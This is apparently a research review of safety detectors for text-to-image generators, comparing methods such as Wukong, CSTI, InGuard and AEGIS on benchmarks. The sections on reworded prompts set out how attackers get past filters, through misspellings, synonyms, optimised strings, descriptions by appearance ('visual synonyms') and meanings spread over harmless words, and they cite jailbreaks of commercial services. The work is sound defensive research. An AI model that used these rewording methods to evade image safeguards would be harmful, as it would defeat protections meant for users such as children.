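Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, measured how the seed affects the pictures generated from three collections of unsafe prompts, using ten pictures per prompt, each with a different seed. They created the third collection, Wukong-demons, which contains 7,640 prompts written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model labelled the resulting pictures.

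| Collection | Unsafe pictures | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten |
|---|---|---|
| CoPro | 21.4% | 56.1% |
| I2P | 32.3% | 82.8% |
| Wukong-demons | 54.3% | 90.3% |

If every I2P prompt had the same 32% chance of producing an unsafe picture, about 98% would do so at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure was 83%, so the wording and the seed both matter.

A prompt filter can't take the seed into account, so it refuses many requests whose pictures would have been safe. *InGuard* reports that its prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that produced a safe picture, depending on the generator, though many of those prompts did ask for forbidden content.

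Waiting is practical because the contents of a picture take shape early. Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt for a bloody bathroom scene during the first denoising step, then used a prompt for a dog on grass for the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood. This is a single example, but it fits the prompt-switching experiment behind NaviT2I, the backdoor detector that uses only the first step.

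### Making a half-formed image readable

After a few steps, the array still looks like noise to a person. Wukong, a detector named after a character in Chinese legend who can recognise disguised demons, extracts information from it with the generator's own cross-attention layers. It reverses their usual direction by sending queries from seven unsafe concepts, such as "violence", to the image positions:

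*F* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)*V*, with *Q* = *W*ₖ*E* and *K* = *W*_q φ

*E* holds the embeddings of the seven concepts, and φ holds the features of the forming image. The matrices *W*ₖ and *W*_q come from the generator, which has already learned to match words with image regions. The values, *V*, come from a new matrix that the developers train. A small network converts the result into seven probabilities, and the software stops the generator if any exceeds 0.5. The check runs at step 10 of 50.

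Liu and colleagues labelled each test case by its finished picture. Wukong's AUC was 95.5% on Wukong-demons, 87.7% on I2P and 93.6% on CoPro. OpenAI's moderation service, the best of the text filters, reached 78.3%, 81.8% and 83.8%. No text filter could have been perfect in this test, because the same prompt can produce pictures with different labels when the seed changes.

Wukong was less reliable on disguised prompts, though it still did much better than the text filters. Its AUC was 83.4% on MMA-Diffusion, 87.9% on SneakyPrompt and 91.8% on Ring-A-Bell, while the best text filter scored 65.1%, 57.9% and 59.3%. Wukong's chance of ranking a safe picture as more suspicious than an unsafe one rose from under 5% on Wukong-demons to between 8% and 17% on these prompts, though Liu and colleagues call the decline in performance minimal.

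Wukong took about 1.9 seconds to refuse a request on an Nvidia RTX A5000 GPU, while generating the picture and then checking it took over 10 seconds. The paper's timings for the separate stages add up to only 7.9 seconds for a complete picture, so the real difference may be smaller. Liu and colleagues also describe Wukong as about as accurate as image filters, but they didn't test any image filters.

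Wukong relies on the layers of one particular generator. A service that offers several generators would have to train and maintain a separate detector for each. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, avoid most of this work by turning every generator's array into a small preview picture, which a single shared classifier can check. The generator's normal decoder is a large network, so they replace it with a linear formula:

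*x̂* = *Wz* + *b*

The array is *z*, the preview is *x̂*, and training fits *W* and *b* to match the normal decoder's output as closely as possible. The previews are blurry and have the wrong colours, but 100 training examples were enough to make the scenes recognisable. The smallest version has 12 parameters, probably one weight for each combination of the four numbers at a position in Stable Diffusion's array and the three colours of a pixel.

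Much of the noise left in the preview is in its fine detail, so a filter then removes that detail. The classifier trained on nearly finished pictures first and noisier ones later, because starting with the noisiest could teach it to recognise patterns in the noise instead of unsafe content.

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on pictures from five generators and tested it at step 20 of 50. Its F1 score was 86% to 90% on those five. On generators it had not been trained on, it scored 88% for Qwen-Image and 87% for Z-Image, but only 74% for Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. Adapting FlowGuard to a new generator required only fitting a new *W* and *b*, which takes no safety labels.

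The human-labelled test pictures make these results fairly credible, but the comparison with other methods is weak. The other methods were image checkers not trained on noisy previews, and one of them flagged everything. Another has a published recall of 100% and a precision of 2% on a set where half the pictures were unsafe. Those figures can't both be right, because even flagging every picture would give a precision of 50%.

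Yang and colleagues report that the linear formula cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. In the Wukong timings, ordinary decoding takes under half a second, so the 8.1 seconds probably includes other work.

InGuard, which Alibaba researchers introduced in September 2026, estimates the finished array directly. It works with newer generators in which the network predicts a velocity, *v*, the direction from noise towards the finished image. If *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished array, the estimate is

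*x*₁ = *x*ₜ + (1 − *t*)*v*

For example, if one value in the array is −0.2 at *t* = 0.4 and its velocity is 1.0, the estimate is −0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.4. The generator has already computed *v*, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. In one nine-step example, the estimate showed a recognisable scene by the third step, while the array was still visibly noisy.

An image-recognition network with 89 million parameters then checks the estimate at step 4 of 9, 5 of 10 or 9 of 20, depending on the generator. *InGuard* also compares this early check with the same kind of network applied to finished pictures, which the Wukong tests did not do. The early check's F1 score was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower.

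The halfway check is the last of InGuard's three stages. A classifier first grades the text embedding, and the system refuses the most severe requests immediately. For less severe ones, it edits the embedding to remove the forbidden concept and lets the generator continue. This editing made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, leaving the rest for the halfway check.

The developers tested the whole system on 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, along with harmless requests. They compared it with a conventional system that checks the prompt with a separate text classifier and then checks the finished picture. The ranges cover five generators.

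| System | Requests with no unsafe picture | Harmless requests refused or altered |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44.3–56.7% | – |
| Text classifier and finished-picture check | 97.0–98.8% | 9.3–10.6% |
| InGuard | 97.9–98.8% | 2.6–4.5% |

InGuard's advantage is that it disturbs fewer harmless requests, but this is partly because its policy differs. It usually edited milder prompts, while the conventional system refused them. The last column also leaves out prompts that were labelled risky but would have produced a safe picture, and a cautious filter is most likely to intervene on these.

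### Finding risky words inside diffusion transformers

Wukong's approach doesn't carry over directly to diffusion transformers, which have no separate cross-attention layers. Zhang and colleagues designed AHV-D&S to use the joint attention weights between image positions and words. The method weakens the influence of risky words without refusing the request.

Each attention layer performs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. FLUX.1-dev has 57 layers with 24 heads each, or 1,368 heads in total. For every token and head, the software averages the weights from the 5% of image positions that attend to the token most. This gives each token a list of 1,368 numbers, its attention head vector. The software compares the vector with stored examples:

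risk = similarity to a risky concept − highest similarity to any safe concept

A positive result marks the token as risky. The software then subtracts 50 times the risk from the token's attention scores. For example, if the token's similarity were 0.9 to the risky concept and 0.7 to the safe one, the risk would be 0.2 and the reduction would be 10. This would multiply the token's weight by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, before the layer rescales the weights to add up to one. In heads that respond strongly to the risky concept, the safe similarity counts for less, which helps catch words that are risky only in combination.

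To test whether the vectors reflect meaning, Zhang and colleagues recorded them for 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of ordinary object. A simple classifier identified the object from the vector 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell from close to 100% at the first denoising step to about 94% by the last. But these objects were harmless, and the prompts named them openly. Vectors for nudity also resembled one another more than they resembled those for safe objects, but the paper doesn't give a recall or false positive rate for detecting nudity.

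The table gives the main results, which are based on the finished pictures. It shows how many sexual pictures remained with each defence, as a percentage of the number without any defence. The last row gives the best result on each collection among six earlier methods that suppress concepts inside the generator.

| Defence | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHV-D&S | 40.9% | 69.2% | 28.3% | 59.1% |
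| Keyword filter | 97.1% | 32.2% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Best earlier method | 50.7% | 97.3% | 36.1% | 61.8% |

AHV-D&S did better than the earlier methods on every collection, but a keyword filter was more than twice as effective on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. These prompts combine several explicit terms, so a word list catches many of them, but suppressing one word may not stop the others from producing the same picture. The two methods fail on different prompts, so they could work well together.

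The remaining percentages may overstate the danger, because the automatic detector also counts bare feet, bellies and armpits. In a test with 100 explicit prompts, 45.9% of the detections remained with AHV-D&S, and more than half of those were bellies or armpits. Human raters gave its pictures an average sexual content score of 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 without the defence.

### The signal in classifier-free guidance

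The detectors above each need a trained image classifier or a set of stored attention patterns. Li and colleagues looked for a simpler signal in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, published in October 2026. Their detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), uses the two passes that classifier-free guidance already makes at every step. It subtracts the network's internal activations in the unprompted pass from those in the prompted pass:

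*D*ₜ = *H*ₜ(prompt) − *H*ₜ(empty prompt)

CSTI measures this difference in one layer near the middle of the network. The layer has many channels, each of which records one feature at every image position. For each channel, the detector calculates the mean of the differences and their root mean square (RMS), which measures their size regardless of sign:

mean = (1/*n*) Σ *D* and RMS = √[(1/*n*) Σ *D*²]

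Suppose a channel has four positions. If the differences are all 0.4, their mean and RMS are both 0.4. If two are 0.4 and two are −0.4, the RMS is still 0.4 but the mean is zero. A detector using only the mean would miss the second pattern, and one using only the RMS couldn't distinguish it from the first. In tests at a 5% false positive rate, average recall was 85.9% with only the mean, 82.6% with only the RMS and 94.5% with both.

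CSTI joins the measurements from steps 5, 10 and 15 into one list and compresses it to 128 numbers. A linear classifier turns these into a risk score. Li and colleagues trained separate nudity and violence classifiers for each generator, using 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless examples, none of which came from an attack.

CSTI's threshold for actual use was set by scoring another 200 harmless prompts. CSTI flags a request if no more than 14 of those prompts scored at least as high. This should keep the false positive rate at or below 7.5% if new harmless prompts are similar to the 200. The measured average was 4.2%, but versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 had rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%, well above the limit. The harmless test prompts evidently differed from those used to set the threshold, so an operator can't rely on the guarantee.

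The signal appears early. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, measuring at step 5 alone gave a recall of 88.4% for nudity and 85.2% for violence, and measuring at step 15 alone gave 92.2% overall. Waiting for all three measurements therefore adds only a few points of recall, but it greatly reduces false alarms under the ordinary threshold.

### Seven detectors at the same false positive rate

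Li and colleagues compared CSTI with six other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, XL and 3.5 Medium, and on Z-Image. The first three generators use a U-Net, and the last two use a transformer. Three of the six detectors, the NSFW Text Classifier, Latent Guard and GuardT2I, work before denoising starts. The other three work during generation: Wukong; IGD, which classifies the noise the network predicts; and DAG, which looks for harmful concepts in attention maps.

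The table gives recall in per cent at a 5% false positive rate. In cells with two figures, the first is for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) and the second is for Z-Image (2025). The average weights nudity and violence equally.

| Unsafe prompts | Text classifier | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | IGD | Wukong | DAG | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 26 | 52 / 55 | 85 / 84 | 97 / 77 | 80 / 92 | 84 / 95 | 100 / 99 |
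| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 46 | 56 / 60 | 56 / 56 | 94 / 37 | 85 / 96 | 79 / 65 | 96 / 93 |
| Custom set, nudity | 24 | 55 / 55 | 66 / 69 | 85 / 71 | 81 / 48 | 55 / 77 | 100 / 100 |
| P4D, nudity | 12 | 56 / 55 | 48 / 48 | 96 / 82 | 90 / 86 | 63 / 76 | 96 / 93 |
| I2P, nudity | 11 | 20 / 22 | 50 / 50 | 97 / 92 | 87 / 79 | 87 / 95 | 99 / 96 |
| UnlearnDiff, nudity | 14 | 21 / 22 | 48 / 49 | 97 / 90 | 77 / 88 | 37 / 97 | 99 / 95 |
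| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 35 | 55 / 55 | 25 / 25 | 97 / 86 | 94 / 71 | 39 / 25 | 100 / 99 |
| I2P, violence | 21 | 19 / 20 | 17 / 18 | 77 / 83 | 77 / 71 | 23 / 29 | 83 / 92 |
| **Average** | 25 | 40 / 41 | 40 / 40 | 91 / 80 | 84 / 76 | 49 / 55 | 95 / 96 |

CSTI had the highest recall in 37 of 40 tests across the five generators. The text classifier caught between 11% and 46% of the prompts, whichever generator was used. The classifier had looked much stronger in Qi and colleagues' tests of SafeGuider, but those tests used a threshold that flagged far more harmless captions.

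Detectors that work during generation don't always have high recall. DAG did only slightly better on average than the two embedding detectors, and caught a quarter of the violent Ring-A-Bell prompts on Z-Image. IGD and Wukong did worse on Z-Image than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, probably because their developers designed them for older generators. Li and colleagues had to adapt some of the rival detectors to different architectures, so weak adaptations may explain part of the gap.

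In the new comparison, CSTI beats Latent Guard and GuardT2I by a wide margin, but the comparison leaves out SafeGuider, FlowGuard and InGuard. SafeGuider is the most important omission because it did far better than GuardT2I in its developers' tests, so the best embedding detector might come much closer to CSTI.

Li and colleagues counted every prompt in the unsafe collections as unsafe, whatever picture it produced. This labelling matters most for newer generators, because attackers optimised many of the prompts against older ones. *InGuard* reports that only 11% of MMA-Diffusion prompts and 16% of I2P prompts produced pornographic pictures on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version of Z-Image. Many of the prompts that CSTI caught on Z-Image may therefore have been harmless. Letting a harmless prompt from these collections pass still counted as a miss, which put detectors trained on picture labels,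 like Wukong, at a disadvantage.

The 5% false positive rate also applies to each concept separately. An operator who used both the nudity and violence detectors would wrongly flag between 5% and 10% of harmless requests, depending on how much their errors overlapped. Each additional detector could add more false positives, unless the operator set every detector to flag fewer requests and accepted lower recall.

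Harmless prompts are also harder to recognise as harmless when they resemble unsafe requests. Li and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,600 such prompts from OVERT, a collection that Cheng and colleagues built to measure unnecessary refusals. The table shows the percentage that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38.4 | 38.4 |
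| GuardT2I | 32.5 | 26.1 |
| Wukong | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| Latent Guard | 16.4 | 14.2 |
| IGD | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| DAG | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| CSTI | 5.3 | 8.3 |

CSTI did well, but only after Li and colleagues had adapted it and the other trainable detectors with 200 similar OVERT prompts. They don't report recall after this adaptation, so we don't know how many more unsafe prompts the detectors missed because of it.

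### What waiting costs

All these methods need access to the generator's internal values, so customers of a closed service cannot install them. CSTI also needs the unprompted pass, which some fast generators leave out. Their operators would have to add it back just for the detector.

The methods differ in how long they wait and how much work a new generator requires:

| Method | What it checks | When it decides | Work for a new generator |
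|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | Image features | Step 10 of 50 | Train the classifier on labelled pictures |
| FlowGuard | A rough preview | Step 20 of 50 in the main test | Fit the linear formula without safety labels |
| InGuard | The text embedding, then an estimate of the finished array | Before denoising, then after 44–50% of the steps | Train both classifiers |
| CSTI | The difference between two passes | Step 15 of 50 | Train a small classifier for each concept |
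| AHV-D&S | Attention to each token | At every step in roughly the first 60% of the process, without refusing | Record new reference vectors |

In Li and colleagues' tests, stopping after step 15 cut the time spent on a refused request by 61% to 72%. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, the time fell from 2.7 to 0.8 seconds with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 62 to 23 seconds with Z-Image. Twenty-three seconds is still a long time for a request that a prompt filter might have refused almost instantly.

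These savings apply only to refused requests. If 10 in 1,000 requests are unsafe and CSTI stops them all, the service avoids 350 of 50,000 denoising steps, or 0.7%. Early detection therefore saves little computing power compared with checking finished pictures, unless unsafe requests are common. AHV-D&S adds time to every request because it makes an extra pass before generation and keeps updating its measurements. It raised the average time per picture from 5.8 to 8.2 seconds on an Nvidia A800.

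Retraining time varies much more. Training and calibrating CSTI for one concept takes 600 prompts, each run for 15 steps. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, that is about 8 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4 hours for Z-Image. InGuard's halfway detector was trained on up to 50,000 generated examples per generator. Generating that many at 5 to 28 seconds each would take 3 to 16 days on a single Nvidia H20 processor. A smaller set may be enough, since on Z-Image-Turbo the detector's F1 score was 90.2% with 5,000 examples and 92.9% with 50,000.

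## Why reworded prompts get past detectors

Countless prompts can describe the same picture. A detector recognises only some of them, and an attacker needs just one that gets past the detector and still makes the generator produce the picture. Adding words to a blocklist therefore never catches every such prompt, but this alone doesn't establish how hard the remaining ones are to find.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the wordings an attacker tries. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* wordings passes would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 wordings and 92% for 50.

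Repeated attempts to get past a detector are not really independent, because they are all wordings of the same request. A detector with 95% recall might miss one wording in twenty of every request, in which case someone who kept rewording would nearly always get through. It might instead miss every wording of one request in twenty, in which case rewording would be pointless. A test set with only one wording per request can't distinguish these possibilities.

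A reworded prompt has to pass the detector and still produce the intended picture. If 10% of wordings pass and a fifth of those produce the picture, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. An attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, but an operator who suspends accounts after a few refusals would stop most attackers long before their fiftieth attempt.

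### When the detector reads what the generator reads

An embedding detector uses the same representation as the generator, so rewording a prompt doesn't help an attacker if the embedding barely changes. The attacker has to find an embedding that the detector classifies as safe but the generator turns into an unsafe picture. This probably explains why adaptive attacks on GuardT2I and SafeGuider mostly yielded prompts that passed the detector but no longer produced unsafe pictures.

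The task is harder but not impossible, since different embeddings can also lead to similar pictures.

### Kinds of rewording

Take a drawing service for children that bans pictures of cigarettes. The plain request is "a man smoking a cigarette".

| Rewording | Example | What it can get past | What may still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling | a man smoking a cigarrette | A list that matches exact words | Spelling correction, or an embedding detector |
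| Synonym | a man having a smoke | A list without that phrase | A text classifier or an embedding detector |
| Optimised string | Word fragments that software has chosen to imitate the original embedding | A word list | An embedding detector, or a classifier that notices gibberish |
| Appearance or association | a man holding a thin white paper tube with a glowing tip | Text and embedding detectors | A check late in generation or on the finished picture |
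| Meaning spread over harmless words | a man outside a bar, two fingers at his lips, a grey wisp in front of his face | Any check that scores words one at a time | A language model that considers the whole scene, or a check of the picture |

*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression over time. As services added better filters, attackers moved from explicit words to synonyms, then to optimised strings, and most recently to ordinary sentences that evoke a forbidden picture by association.

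Each kind of rewording can keep the attacker from getting the intended image. A misspelling helps only if the text encoder still connects it with the intended word. A description by appearance can fit more than one object, so a prompt for "a paper tube with a glowing tip" may produce a candle.

### Plain and adversarial prompts in one benchmark

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025, compared twelve prompt checkers on three sets of prompts:

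- 10,000 harmless prompts came from DiffusionDB, the collection of prompts by real users.
- 3,750 unsafe prompts covered nine subjects, from sexual content to copyright. People selected them from 8,797 candidates.
- 2,000 adversarial prompts came from MMA-Diffusion. Half were optimised strings, and half were the same strings without the fragments that aren't dictionary words.

Many published scores are based on the I2P prompt collection. During the selection, human annotators judged 36% of its prompts to be safe or irrelevant to image safety. They classed another 35% as copyright problems, a category the original labels lacked.

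The table gives the percentage of each set that the checkers flagged. The first column of results combines the nine subjects. The second covers only sexual prompts, which are the fairest comparison for the adversarial ones because MMA-Diffusion's prompts all concern nudity. "With examples" means the language model received sample judgments along with its instructions.

| Checker | All plain unsafe | Plain sexual | Optimised strings | Strings with dictionary words only | Harmless |
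|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 17 | 31 | 13 | 14 | 1.6 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 77 | 87 | 98 | 94 | 14.6 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 46 | 76 | 98 | 95 | 2.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 21 | 68 | 79 | 77 | 1.1 |
| Azure | 17 | 46 | 63 | 58 | 0.2 |
| Google | 74 | 71 | 84 | 77 | 9.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 30 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 90 | 99 | 88 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 69 | 84 | 97 | 84 | 6.7 |
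| GPT-4o | 89 | 93 | 99 | 88 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 84 | 86 | 97 | 86 | 28.7 |

The twelfth checker, Llama Guard 3, flagged nothing at all.

The word list did much worse on optimised adversarial prompts than on plain sexual ones, but every other checker in the table did better, probably because the optimised prompts look strange or still contain suggestive words. Removing the fragments made the prompts look more natural, and every checker except the word list then caught fewer of them. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that natural-sounding rewordings are harder to separate from harmless prompts.

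The attack's developers presumably didn't tune these strings to fool the particular checkers in the table. The scores therefore measure how well the checkers handle a fixed set of strange prompts, which is easier than stopping someone who keeps trying new prompts.

The DistilBERT classifier is the small public version of DiffGuard. Its model card gives an accuracy and F1 score of 0.95, but here it missed more than half of the plain unsafe prompts. The overall recall that Jin and colleagues report is higher, at 63%, because it includes the adversarial prompts, which the classifier nearly always caught.

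### Passing the checks and producing the picture

Jin and colleagues also ran complete attacks, starting from 400 unsafe prompts on subjects other than copyright. GPT-4o-mini checked each reworded prompt, and an image classifier called Multihead Detector checked each picture. GPT-4o and then human annotators judged whether the pictures that passed were harmful. The ranges cover seven generators.

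| Attack | Kind of rewording | Passed both checks | Passed and was harmful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Meaning spread over harmless descriptions | 54.0–58.5% | 4.3–8.0% |
| PGJ | Description by appearance | 49.8–52.3% | 1.3–5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | Word substitution | 6.8–8.3% | 6.3–8.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimised strings | 4.3–5.3% | 4.0–5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Optimised strings | 0.5–0.8% | 0–0.5% |

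Prompts reworded as natural descriptions got past the checks about half the time, several times as often as the other rewordings. But only about 2% to 14% of those that passed produced a harmful picture, apparently because the rewording had usually removed the unsafe content. Counting only the prompts that passed would make DACA and PGJ look far more dangerous than SneakyPrompt, although all three produced harmful pictures at fairly similar rates.

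For the other three attacks, GPT-4o judged every picture that passed the checks to be harmful, whichever generator made it. This is suspicious, and the benchmark may have counted a pass differently for these attacks. The main results also lack a success rate for the original prompts, so it's hard to tell how much harm the rewording removed. Subjects such as disinformation and harassment are difficult to recognise in a picture, whatever the prompt.

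### Pictures evoked by association

Huang and colleagues studied descriptions by appearance more closely. They call such a prompt a visual synonym. One of their illustrations is spilled red paint, which a generator may draw much like blood. The text encoder, however, places this phrase near spilled blue paint. Their definition requires

similarity(synonym, harmless phrase) − similarity(synonym, explicit phrase) ≥ δ

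where δ is a chosen positive margin. With invented numbers, the red paint might have a similarity of 0.9 to the blue paint and 0.4 to a bloody crime scene, a difference of 0.5. An embedding detector would then have good reason to pass the prompt.

Huang and colleagues compared the generator's internal activity for visual synonyms with its activity for an openly violent phrase to find out when the unsafe content appears. Early in denoising, the activity for the synonyms resembled that for harmless prompts, but at intermediate steps it moved towards that for explicit ones.

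This could be a problem for detectors that decide early. Wukong checks at step 10 of 50 and CSTI finishes measuring at step 15, which may be too soon for these prompts. CSTI's high recall at a 5% false positive rate was measured on other kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether CSTI would catch these prompts. FlowGuard and InGuard usually wait until 40% to 50% of the steps are complete and might do better.

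Huang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that best separated visual synonyms from harmless prompts. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. To test these heads, they collected the 20 strongest responses from each of the top five for violence. Of these 100 responses, 96 came from unsafe pictures, compared with 19 for five randomly chosen heads. For nudity, the figures were 100 and 9.

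Their defence, AEGIS, changes what these heads contribute instead of refusing the prompt. If *v* is a head's contribution and *a* is its contribution for an explicit phrase, the new contribution is

*v*′ = *v* − α*w*‖*v*‖*â*, with *w* = min(1, max(0, cos(*v*, *a*)/β))

Here *â* is *a* scaled to length 1, α sets the strength of the correction, and β is the similarity at which the correction reaches full strength. If β were 0.5, a similarity of 0.1 would give a fifth of the full correction, and a negative similarity would give none. A prompt for chopped tomatoes should therefore change much less than one that leads to gore.

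The table shows the percentage of pictures that automatic detectors judged unsafe. SafeGuider, which reads the text embedding, appears for comparison.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | With SafeGuider | With AEGIS | FLUX.1, no defence | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, visual synonyms | 98 | 37 | 3 | 85 | 40 |
| Nudity, I2P | 45 | 7 | 2 | 37 | 13 |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 73 | 9 | 1 | 39 | 7 |
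| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 94 | 22 | 9 | 86 | 48 |
| Violence, visual synonyms | 65 | 11 | 0 | 58 | 26 |
| Violence, I2P | 13 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 49 | 10 | 3 | 86 | 12 |

SafeGuider did much worse on visual synonyms for nudity than on the other collections, as expected if the synonyms' embeddings look harmless. It still prevented more than half of the unsafe pictures, so these embeddings must retain some trace of the forbidden content.

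AEGIS nearly eliminated unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but left many on FLUX.1, which is newer and uses a diffusion transformer. The two undefended Ring-A-Bell rates for FLUX.1 are identical to two decimal places, so one may be a copying error.

Huang and colleagues used visual synonyms to help select the attention heads, an advantage the rival defences lacked. When they gave the same kind of training examples to ESD, a method that retrains the generator to forget a concept, its failure rate on nudity fell from 80% to zero, with a small loss in image quality. Earlier defences therefore seem to be weaker partly because of what they were trained on. AEGIS's remaining advantage is that it alters harmless pictures less.

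An adaptive attacker who knew which heads AEGIS used could make them respond less, but the changed prompts drifted away from the original request and almost never produced unsafe pictures. AEGIS increased the time per picture from 3.1 to 4.0 seconds.

Huang and colleagues' 98% success rate without a defence doesn't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues' results for PGJ, which also describes things by appearance. Huang and colleagues tested only nudity and violence, had no filters in front of the undefended generator, and relied on automatic judges. They may also have used prompts already known to work. Their result shows what a good visual synonym can do, whereas Jin and colleagues measured how often an automatic attempt to write one succeeds.

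### Reports on commercial generators

Indirect requests also work on current commercial services. Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) that the security company Mindgard had made SpaceXAI's Grok draw sexual and violent images with a simple prompt that didn't explicitly ask for them, and that the same trick had worked on ChatGPT. Kern reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (October 2026) that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's blocks on nude pictures, and that newer models were said to be more vulnerable.

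Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) describes a milder case. Google's Gemini refused to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, but did so when asked to make her look more "western". These reports show that rewording can work, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Unsafe content has no single signature

Rewording would be less useful if all unsafe prompts had something in common that a safeguard could recognise. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested this idea on text embeddings. They wrote 30 unsafe terms for each of seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm, and found the main directions along which each category's embeddings lie. They then measured how much of an embedding, *x*, a set of directions, *U*, captures:

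coverage = ‖*U*ᵀ*x*‖² / ‖*x*‖²

For example, if an embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and *U* contains only the first axis, the coverage is 0.36.

The unsafe categories overlapped no more than unrelated harmless categories did, whereas related groups of dog breeds clearly overlapped. Directions learned from six unsafe categories covered the seventh poorly, and adding more directions didn't fix this. The terms in one category spread over about 22 directions, and the terms in all seven spread over about 187. If the categories shared most of their structure, the combined figure would have been much closer to 22.

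A broader definition of unsafety causes false alarms on harmless terms about neighbouring subjects. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones. It caught 94.5% of new unsafe terms and flagged only 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but it also flagged 27% of harmless terms on subjects such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports.

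These experiments mainly concern safeguards that remove unsafe directions from an embedding. Even this simple classifier caught most of the new unsafe terms, so the experiments don't show that a detector with a single safety score must fail. But the classifier had trained on other unsafe terms and wasn't tested on deliberately reworded prompts. A detector trained on a few kinds of unsafe content is likely to miss others, and extending it to cover them may block more harmless requests.

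Park and colleagues' own safeguard, CALM, uses pairs of unsafe phrases and harmless counterparts. For each pair, it calculates

margin = similarity to the unsafe phrase − similarity to its counterpart

If a prompt's similarity is 0.7 to the unsafe side and 0.5 to the harmless side, the margin is 0.2. CALM combines the margins within each category, picks at most three categories, and shifts only the offending tokens towards the harmless side. It also makes a related correction during early denoising.

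On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CALM reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 79.7% to 7.6%, and of MMA-Diffusion prompts from 96.2% to 18.2%. In a smaller test, the success rate was 45.6% after removing one shared set of directions, compared with 6.7% with CALM. Like AEGIS, CALM was weaker on FLUX.1, where 43.0% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded.

### Using a language model to judge and rewrite

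A language model can consider what a whole prompt means, which should help with unsafe ideas spread over harmless words. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, combine such a model with simpler checks. Their system, VALOR, appeared at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2026 and works in five steps:

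1. It looks for words on a blocklist and compares the prompt's meaning with a set of unsafe phrases.
2. It looks for combinations that are inappropriate together, such as pole dancing in a parliament.
3. It analyses the grammar to find prohibitions. A notice that forbids naked running is harmless as text, but an image generator may ignore the word "forbidden" and draw the runner.
4. If any check finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt, with instructions that depend on the problem.
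5. An image checker examines the picture. If it finds unsafe content, VALOR generates another picture in a safer style, such as an illustration.

The defender can reword the prompt, as PEPPER does against planted triggers. An optimised string depends on its exact tokens, so rewording should usually break it. Preserving the user's original intent is harder than with planted triggers, because the user may want an unsafe image.

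Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with four language models and four image generators. On sexual I2P prompts, the share of safe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 67.9% without VALOR to between 86.7% and 92.7% with it, depending on the language model. On four collections of adversarial prompts, VALOR removed 98% to 100% of the harmful content. It added about 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

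The choice of language model also affected how well VALOR recognised hidden intent. The smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, missed 31% to 33% of the relevant prompts, while the other three each missed at most 8%. The paper describes the intent check as a grammatical rule, which should give the same result with any language model. But the results differed, so the language model evidently influences the decision.

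Most of VALOR's safety gain seems to come from rewriting prompts. In one test, 91.5% of pictures were safe without protection, 96.8% with the full system, and 97.3% when VALOR rewrote every prompt. The checks are useful mainly because they leave most harmless prompts alone. The full system wrongly treated 6.5% of harmless prompts as unsafe, while rewriting every prompt means treating all of them as unsafe.

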